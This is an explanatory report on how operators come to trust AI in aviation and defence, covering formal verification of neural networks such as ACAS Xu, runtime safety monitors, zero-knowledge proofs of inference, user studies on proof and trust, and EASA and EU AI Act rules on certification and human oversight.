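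Pilots' associations have an interest in how many pilots are employed and in the value of the data pilots generate. They want companies to use data from pilots' work only with collective consent and to pay for the commercial benefit. These interests don't make their safety arguments wrong, but they do make an association's position weak evidence of whether an individual pilot would switch a system off.

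Employers can refuse a safety system that operators might have welcomed, as Uber did when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Buyers can decline to order a system or set conditions it can't meet. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that if Pentagon lawyers and compliance officers define trust, they will fund ways of assigning blame more than tools that help soldiers win, and adoption will stay low. Slow certification can also keep adoption low, and a survey of operators would not detect any of these obstacles.

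In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that trust is hardest to build at the organisational level. They think armed forces must change their command structures, training and careers before AI can be much use to commanders. They drew on interviews with experts and users but give no figures for how often organisations, rather than operators, delay adoption.

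Another War on the Rocks commentary compares AI with the arrival of instrument flying nearly a century ago, when pilots had to learn to trust dials over their own senses. Training that could have helped them was available, but the US Army Air Corps did not use it.

### The US Air Force debate of 2026

American leaders disagreed publicly in 2026 about how far airmen should defer to AI. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall took nearly the opposite position, which is summarized in the headline of Stassis (2026), *‘Let the AI do it’*.

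*'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a discussion at an Air Force conference in September about drone attacks that leave only seconds to respond. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that operators must trust their equipment enough to press the button. He expects people to begin "in the loop", approving what the system does, and eventually to activate it and stay outside the loop. He and the other speaker Barrett quotes work for suppliers, so their remarks show what the industry wants from airmen, not what airmen think.

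The proposed remedies are mostly organisational. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. The news site MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, told an earlier conference that trust has to come from leadership, culture and risk management as well as technical transparency. Relying partly on leadership is realistic when nobody can fully explain a system, but good leadership can also persuade people to trust a bad one.

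Kendall's own proposal is easier to test. He considers simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and uncrewed wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Exercises would let pilots judge a wingman by flying with it instead of reading about it. To calibrate their trust, the exercises would have to include the wingman's failures, because a programme of only successful flights would have the same weakness as the video that won over the fighter pilots.

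## Proofs and runtime monitors as evidence about the machine

Operators often have no time to check a machine's decision, but another program may be able to check it for them. Engineers can prove in advance that a neural network never gives certain outputs, or add a simple monitor that overrides the network near a safety limit. They can also verify the part of a system that chooses between actions, or produce cryptographic evidence of which model gave an answer.

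### Proving properties of a neural network

To prove something about a neural network, engineers must first state an input region and an output condition. The region is a set of possible inputs, such as every crosswind between 10 knots from the left and 10 knots from the right. The condition is what the output must satisfy for all of them. If f is the network, X the region and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

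f(x) is in Y for every x in X

A verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in X that gives an output outside Y. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Testing can't prove that none exists, because nobody can try every input in a continuous region.

The search is hard because many networks use ReLU nodes, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each node can therefore be on or off, and a network with n such nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off nodes.

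Suppose a tiny network calculates how many seconds of extra spacing to add between two aircraft in a crosswind of x knots, where negative x means wind from the left. One node outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The extra spacing is the sum of the two outputs, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 15 seconds for winds between −10 and 10 knots.

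A quick check of ranges fails because each node's output lies between 0 and 10, which alone would allow a total of 20. The verification program can then split the region in two. The second node is off for winds from the right, and the first node is off for winds from the left, so the total is at most 10 in each half. Both halves satisfy the condition, which completes the proof.

Better tools can often avoid the split by using a straight line as the upper limit for each node. Over this range, the first node never exceeds (10 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (10 − x)/2. These limits add up to 10 because x cancels out.

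*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made such proofs practical for a real aviation prototype, a neural-network version of ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu gives an uncrewed aircraft turning advice so that it can avoid another aircraft. Its developers had replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier testing had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

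Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, each of which can be active or inactive, so a naive search might have to examine 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' program considers a node's two cases separately only when it has to. In about eight hours, it proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving a different property for 41 networks took more than four days, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For one network, it found an input where the advice contradicted the original table.

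### What verification tools can handle

The tools have improved much since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool combined straight-line limits with splitting to solve 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but tools now have only 116 seconds for each of those.

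An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, still far fewer than a leading language model. A network's size is also a poor guide to what a tool has proved about it, since some of the problems for that classifier allow only one pixel to change.

Proofs about image classifiers cover fewer images than the classifiers get right. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes and was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. The winning tool could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A network of the same design that had to withstand changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2% of images, with proofs for 35.5%.

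Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds them, so an input very close to the limit may pass in the proof and fail on the aircraft. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool itself.

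### A monitor that takes over

Engineers can also leave a complex AI unproven and limit what it can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a high-performance controller does the work without any guarantee of safety, a simpler controller serves as a safe backup, and a runtime monitor determines when to switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the backup in Auto-GCAS is the fixed roll and pull-up. Volvo's emergency braking could have served a similar purpose in Tempe if Uber had not disabled it.

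Only the monitor and the backup need proofs, and both can be far simpler than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and it takes 0.2 seconds to react. The distance it needs to stop is

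speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 m

The monitor must therefore act by the time the wall is 12 m away. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the distance sensor. If the sensor reads 3 m too far, the wall is only 9 m away when the reading reaches 12 m. The drone covers 2 m before it starts to brake and hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

Adding a 3 m margin restores the guarantee, as long as the sensor never reads more than 3 m too far.

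| Monitor acts at a reading of | Sensor error | True distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | None | 12 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 12 m | Reads 3 m too far | 9 m | Hits the wall |
| 15 m | Reads 3 m too far | 12 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 15 m | None | 15 m | Stops 3 m short |

The margin causes more nuisance activations. An operator who planned to brake 14 m from the wall would have stopped safely, but the monitor now intervenes first. At this speed, the margin makes it act 0.3 seconds earlier, which a pilot might accept, since the nuisance budget for Auto-GCAS was 1.5 seconds. A less accurate sensor would need a larger margin.

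The other numbers in the formula are assumptions too. If a tailwind reduces braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 14.5 m to stop. If the obstacle is a vehicle approaching at 2 m/s, it covers another 4.4 m while the drone stops. Engineers can include such effects in the proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) accounts for moving obstacles, uncertain sensors and imperfect control. It also proves that the robot can still reach its goal, because a robot that never moved would pass the safety proof alone.

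However, only measurement can show whether the sensor's error stays below 3 m. If one reading in a million exceeds that limit and the sensor takes ten readings a second, the drone will get a bad reading about once every 28 hours of flight.

Some designs don't need a proven backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) relies more on checks during operation. For example, a drone's monitor could check before each movement whether the drone could still stop afterwards. If not, the drone would follow the last stopping path that passed the check. Another extension, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), applies the idea to perception, where a simpler safety component works alongside the machine learning. It favours different algorithms or sensors over duplicates, because two copies of the same network are likely to miss the same obstacle.

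A monitor could also check the seven gaps in each sequence the landing program proposes and, if any were too small, fall back on landing the aircraft first come, first served at a fixed spacing. This would stop the program from using an unsafe gap, provided the monitor had the right aircraft positions and weights. The program could still propose a slow or unfair order.

### Verifying the decision but not the perception

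A system that perceives the world with a neural network can still choose its actions with an ordinary program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, describes a way to verify such programs. They analyse the logical choices separately from the continuous control of the vehicle, using different methods for each.

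The decision-making program is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are stored facts such as "the landing pad is clear", its desires are goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that engineers can write the agent in the Gwendolen language and check it with a model checker, a tool that examines every way the program could run. The model checker works on the same code that will control the robot, so no errors can arise from differences between a model and the finished program.

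A delivery drone might have one rule to land when its battery is low and another to hover when its sensors indicate that someone is on the landing pad. Each rule works when tested alone. A model checker would also try both conditions together, in every possible order, and might find that the drone lands on the person. The engineers could then add a rule that sends the drone to another pad.

Such a proof shows that the drone never chooses to land while it believes someone is on the pad. If the camera misses the person, the drone will land anyway without violating the proven property. If someone is on the pad in one landing out of 50, and the camera misses them once in 100 times, the verified program will land on someone about once in 5,000 landings. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) uses a probabilistic model checker, which can account for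 such errors if engineers know how often they happen.

Even so, the method would be useful in an accident investigation, because it separates decision errors from perception errors. In the Tempe crash, no proof about decisions could have stopped Uber's software from misclassifying the pedestrian. But a model checker could have caught the late alert if someone had specified that the car must warn the operator as soon as it predicts a collision. Because Uber had chosen to delay the braking, the late alert may have resulted more from a missing requirement than from a programming error.

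The method works only on programs with explicit rules, so engineers can't use it directly on a language model that chooses actions. They could instead have the model propose actions and a verified agent decide which ones to allow.

### Evidence of which model ran

After an accident, investigators may need to know exactly what software was running, and a signed log can help. The computer attaches a digital signature to each record, so anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. Such a log could show that a particular version of the landing program proposed a sequence at 14:03 and that the controller accepted it two seconds later. The log still depends on the computer recording events accurately.

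Cryptographic proofs depend less on the supplier's honesty. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which the supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. The supplier then sends a proof with each answer, which the user can check efficiently against the commitment. A supplier who substituted a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof.

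Producing the proofs takes far more work than checking them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that the first complete proof of this kind for GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, required substantial extra computing. An investigator could wait much longer for a proof than a controller with twenty seconds to decide.

Researchers have extended these proofs beyond single answers. *ZKPROV* (2025) distinguishes proofs about a model's output, its training process and its training data. *VeriLoRA* also describes proofs of test results, which could show that a model reached a stated accuracy without revealing the model or the test. These come closest to evidence of quality, but their value depends on the quality of the test.

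None of these proofs shows that an answer was right. If the landing program puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one, the supplier can still produce a valid proof that it did so. The proof also doesn't show that the radar data were accurate. It may help operators mainly by protecting them from unfair blame, because a supplier could not later deny what its system had told them.

### The gap between the specification and the aim

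A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but the properties that Katz and colleagues proved each concern a single piece of advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined what happens when an aircraft follows the advice second after second.

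The researchers started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether any could begin with the aircraft far apart. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They also favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with its advice, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, including some with the original networks and no rounding. The system can therefore satisfy a rule about turning when an aircraft is directly ahead and still collide with that aircraft later.

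A specification can also forbid harmless behaviour. One of the 2017 properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it. Engineers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the counterexamples were a reason to change the specification rather than the networks.

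The wording of the property being proved also matters. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of proving that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without reaching the goal.

Engineers can at least write these properties in terms of distances, speeds and stored facts. It is much harder to specify that a car must brake whenever a pedestrian is present. The network receives a grid of brightness values from a camera, so a formal definition would have to cover every grid that shows a pedestrian, including a child half hidden by a parked car and a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, but exclude a statue and a life-size advertisement. Engineers train networks on examples because they can't write such a definition. If they could, they could use it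 to detect pedestrians.

For images, researchers usually prove something simpler, that the network's answer for one labelled image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This doesn't establish that the network will recognise the next pedestrian, and if its answer for the first image is wrong, the proof shows only that the answer stays wrong under those small changes. Some problems in the 2026 competition use more realistic changes, such as a small movement of the camera. But the examples its designers give are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a moving car's camera shifts much further between frames.

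A second neural network can also define which pictures a proof covers. In another set of problems, a generator network produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verification tool checks whether the network being tested estimates that distance correctly. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen range, but it doesn't cover an overturned lorry if the generator never produces one.

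### Proofs written by AI

Writing a machine-checked proof used to take experts so long that few projects had time for one. AI has made it much faster, at least in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked proofs for three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since written far longer ones.

A proof checker tests every step, so a proof that passes is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it. If AI also speeds up proofs about software, engineers could prove more about monitors and decision-making programs. They could also redo the proofs after every update, since an update can make an old proof irrelevant.

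AI has already made verification tools quicker to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, took two months to create with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. That record is good evidence of reliability, but it comes from testing and does not prove that the tool is correct.

Even with faster proofs, someone still has to write the specification, which states what to prove about a landing program. Mathematicians, by contrast, agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem states long before anyone proved it. A program can meet a careless specification without being safe. For example, if an engineer mistypes a limit and asks for safe gaps whenever the wind is above 30 knots and below 20 knots, any program will pass, because no wind fits the description. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could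 make such a mistake without anyone noticing.

People therefore have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In *LeanSide* (2026), students wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a system translated into formal claims and checked. When students were unsure of a proof, their confidence rose as they confirmed that each formal claim matched what they had meant, not as soon as they saw the word "verified". Operators could make a similar check if engineers translated a system's proven properties into plain language.

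### Whether proof changes trust

Computer scientists often assume that proof will make people trust a system. Jeannette Wing argues in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that formal verification is one way to build users' trust, but does not test this on users. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) distinguishes assurance in the engineering sense, meaning structured evidence that a system meets its specification, from "soft assurances", which are meant to affect what users think and do.

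Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of proof directly in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. In an online study, they asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. The adviser was a human, an AI described as formally verified, an AI described as certified by an inspection agency, or an AI without any quality check.

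| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality check | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the higher median for the verified adviser, but individual investments varied so much that chance could easily explain it. Participants did feel they understood the verified adviser better than the unchecked one (3.30 compared with 2.95 out of 5). That could be a problem, because the researchers had told them little about how either worked.

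Investment results affected trust far more than proof did. Participants later learned that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, and those with a gain trusted the adviser much more. The researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that quality seals for AI generally did not change trust, although they helped if people trusted the organisation that issued them. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted them the most. The weak effect in the investment study may therefore be due partly to poor understanding and partly to participants having no real money at risk.

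People may respond more to a safeguard they can see working. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 27 people, almost all without pilot training, fly simulated surveillance missions with an AI pilot. In some missions, a mathematical safeguard adjusted the aircraft's path only as much as needed to keep it out of range of enemy ships. Participants said afterwards that the safeguard made them trust the AI pilot much more, though the statistical results did not clearly support this.

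The safeguard also seems to have made participants less attentive. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), a presentation on the same research, reports that under a heavy workload, 44.4% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation when the AI avoided the ships for them, compared with 70.3% without automatic avoidance. Each participant answered only one question per mission, so this is a rough measure, but it fits Bainbridge's warning about people left to monitor a machine. If a runtime monitor works only within stated limits, operators still have to notice when conditions exceed them.

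No study appears to have tested whether trained operators, such as pilots or controllers, rely more on a system after being told it has a formal proof. They might respond differently from the public, since they know the work and could understand a specific claim. The wording would probably matter. A controller who hears only that the landing program is "verified" may stop checking things the proof doesn't cover. A controller who hears that the program never proposes too small a gap as long as it has the correct aircraft weights knows to check the weights.

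## What regulators accept as evidence

An air traffic controller can't audit a landing program's training data or repeat its tests, so a regulator has to judge the data and tests before the program enters service. Civil aviation regulators have long judged software, but their usual method does not work for a program that learned from data. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has spent several years developing an alternative and is still writing the rules.

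### From lines of code to training data

Engineers certify conventional aviation software by tracing it to written requirements. For example, a landing program might be required to leave a gap of at least five miles behind a heavy jet. The engineers identify the code that implements this requirement and the tests that check it. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement, because a line without one might do something nobody intended.

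A neural network also runs on code, but the code mostly multiplies and adds, and the network's behaviour depends on parameters set during training. None of these parameters corresponds to the five-mile requirement. Tests that run every line of code are informative for conventional software, but they reveal little about a neural network because a single input may run nearly every line.

EASA's 2024 concept paper, which guides suppliers until binding rules exist, extends the traditional process with "learning assurance". Suppliers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, works on data not used in training, and is robust. EASA still expects conventional requirements for the system as a whole.

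Much of the evidence concerns data. The supplier defines the operational design domain, such as up to eight aircraft in crosswinds of up to 30 knots, and shows that its data cover those conditions. Even a very large data set may include too few examples of some conditions. If a test set of a million arrivals includes only 40 in crosswinds above 25 knots, and the program handles all 40 correctly, its true error rate in such winds could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The supplier would need more data from strong crosswinds or a lower wind limit.

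Engineers often draw software development as a V, with design steps down one side and the matching tests up the other. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, explains that EASA adds a second V to form a W. One V covers the data and the model, and the other covers putting the model into the real system. The separate checks are useful because a model may behave differently on an aircraft's computer than on its developer's.

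EASA accepts that suppliers may not be able to explain or verify a model completely, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a runtime monitor. Its 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, so a landing program that keeps learning in service can't be approved under it.

### Four levels of AI

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI into four levels by its relationship with its user.

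| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | Compiles statistics on past arrivals |
| 1 | Assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out | Proposes a landing order, which the controller then gives to the pilots |
| 2 | Selects or carries out actions while a person oversees it and can override it | Manages an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot manages its attitude and trim |
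| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with little or no human intervention | Flies a delivery drone and reroutes it around a storm |

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether a person or the system carries out the action. If the landing program sends its sequence to the aircraft once the controller approves it, the program is at level 2, even though the controller made the decision.

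At level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. But in EASA's descent example, the pilot does not interfere with the throttles while the AI manages them. The pilot could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone unless they have enough time and information to override the AI. EASA says level 3 will require it to reconsider accountability.

### The state of the rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

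In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds level 3 and two kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and in delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the AI. With remote oversight, the person may not know when the alert itself has failed, a weakness Bainbridge identified in alarms.

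EASA restricts the use of AI according to how much damage its failure could cause. Aviation software has assurance levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. In 2024, EASA said it would initially not accept machine learning in airborne components at levels A or B, and it set similar limits for air traffic control. It considered assurance methods too immature for these systems, whose trustworthiness matters most to operators.

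The June draft may relax this approach slightly. According to the blog post, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless a failure could be catastrophic. EASA's 2024 paper ruled out any such reduction for machine-learning components.

Suppliers also lack an agreed industry standard. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an American engineering organisation, are jointly writing one for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, the same date as a companion report on human factors. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so suppliers may have the standard for months before they have much help applying it.

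### Requirements for people and machine together

EASA asks suppliers to describe a system's users as carefully as the system itself. For each kind of user, the supplier must list their role, responsibilities, expected training and skills, and the tasks they will perform with the AI. It must also describe how users and the AI will work together, including when the AI is not performing as expected. For example, the supplier of a landing program would have to explain what a controller should do if the program slows down during a storm. It could not assume that an expert would take over.

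The supplier also has to state who does each task, which can belong to the person or the AI but not to both at once. At level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the AI helps with the person's goal and the division of tasks is set in advance. At level 2B, called collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal, can reassign tasks as they work, and must communicate and share an understanding of the situation. A landing program that took over spacing during an emergency would have to make sure the controller knew, or each might leave the spacing to the other.

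EASA requires explanations to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes what operators need from what engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. A controller with twenty seconds to decide might need the tightest gap between aircraft and the reason for it, while an investigator might need the full record of the model's inputs and outputs. Since explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive, suppliers should test whether controllers catch more errors when they see explanations.

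The human-factors guidance also covers how people and the AI exchange information, and how the design should handle human errors and system failures. EASA tells regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. They should ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and how the supplier has provided for training, alerts, overriding the AI and recovering from a failure. This lets a regulator refuse approval on the basis of Bainbridge's objection. Uber, for example, would have had to show that one person in a test car could watch an almost uneventful road for hours.

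According to EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, the ethics assessment covers loss of skill and people's attachment to AI, and organisations should adapt their training. An approval based only on tests before deployment could miss both problems, since they develop over months of use.

### Tools whose output someone checks

EASA says that an AI tool an approved aviation organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

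Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to look for cracks in 10,000 X-ray images of aircraft parts, and the AI flags 300. If an inspector examines only those 300, the company is relying on the AI not to have missed any cracks in the other 9,700. If the inspector examines all 10,000, the check is complete but the AI saves little work. The inspector also has to judge each image before seeing the AI's answer, because a suggestion can easily mislead an expert, as the mammography experiment showed.

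The principle is most useful where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. For example, an AI that writes proofs about a runtime monitor would need no qualification for that job if a trusted proof checker verified the proofs, although the proof checker might need qualification.

### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement is modest, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training in AI. A supplier could meet it with a warning that does little to change what people do.

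The article does not yet apply to high-risk systems, because the EU postponed its deadlines in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, while aviation authorities keep their own approval and enforcement procedures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that AI used only to improve efficiency is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger people. A landing program sold to reduce delays would therefore still count if an error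 could bring two aircraft too close together.

### Medical devices and military tests

Medical devices that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028 to comply with the Act (HaystackID, 2026), and must also meet Europe's existing medical-device rules. In the United States, makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. American regulators can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, which gives makers more freedom than EASA's frozen models allow. For some image-reading aids, makers compare doctors' accuracy with and without the device. These studies directly test how the person and the AI perform together, which tests of the software alone cannot do.

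US military testing relies heavily on this kind of evidence. American law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A test with ordinary soldiers can reveal a confusing display that engineers might miss. But it comes late, when changing the design is expensive, and it helps only if someone acts on the results. Exercises had exposed the Patriot's identification problems before the invasion of Iraq, but the problems persisted into the war.

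### Grounds for trust

The best argument for certification is that operators can't gather enough evidence themselves. Suppose a controller uses the landing program for 20,000 sequences in a year and never sees an unsafe one. At 95% confidence, the true rate of unsafe sequences could still be as high as about one in 6,700. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million sequences without an unsafe one. A regulator would struggle to run that many realistic tests too, so it also examines the supplier's data, design and methods.

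Epic's sepsis model provides some evidence for this argument. Individual doctors could hardly have measured from their own patients how many cases the model missed, but an independent test before it went on sale might have shown this.

However, regulators can approve unsafe systems. They certified the Boeing 737 MAX with the MCAS system that later caused two fatal crashes. Certification also shows little sign of helping people calibrate their trust. It made no clear difference to trust in the investment experiment by Tausch and colleagues, although pilots may respond differently to an authority they know. Certification would also not address some of the objections in EASA's survey, such as those about accountability and jobs.

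### Cost and delay

Critics of regulation can point to slow progress. EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, and its proposed rules were still unfinished in September 2026. EUROCAE published its first report on the problem in 2020. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards supporting the AI Act, and had published only one by October 2026. Legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time.

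These dates prove that there was a delay, but not that it did harm. Measuring the harm would require an estimate of how many accidents the delayed systems would have prevented, minus those they would have caused. The closest evidence is the US Navy's statement about the F/A-18 crashes that automatic ground-collision avoidance could have prevented. That suggests late adoption can lead to deaths, but not that certification delayed the system. Some of the delay in AI also comes from unfinished rules. Not knowing what evidence it will need may discourage a supplier more than a demanding standard would.

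The harm done by waiting also depends on what a system is for. A year's delay to a landing program that mainly saves fuel costs money, but people may die if a system that prevents collisions is delayed that long. EASA's proposed credit for systems that make flying safer overall would reflect that difference, provided suppliers could demonstrate the benefit before the system had a record in service. The blog post describes one way to do this, called shadow operations, in which a system runs alongside real work to collect data. A landing program could propose sequences for months without controllers seeing them, and engineers could then compare them with the sequences controllers chose. This would show how good the program's sequences were, but not how controllers would respond to them.
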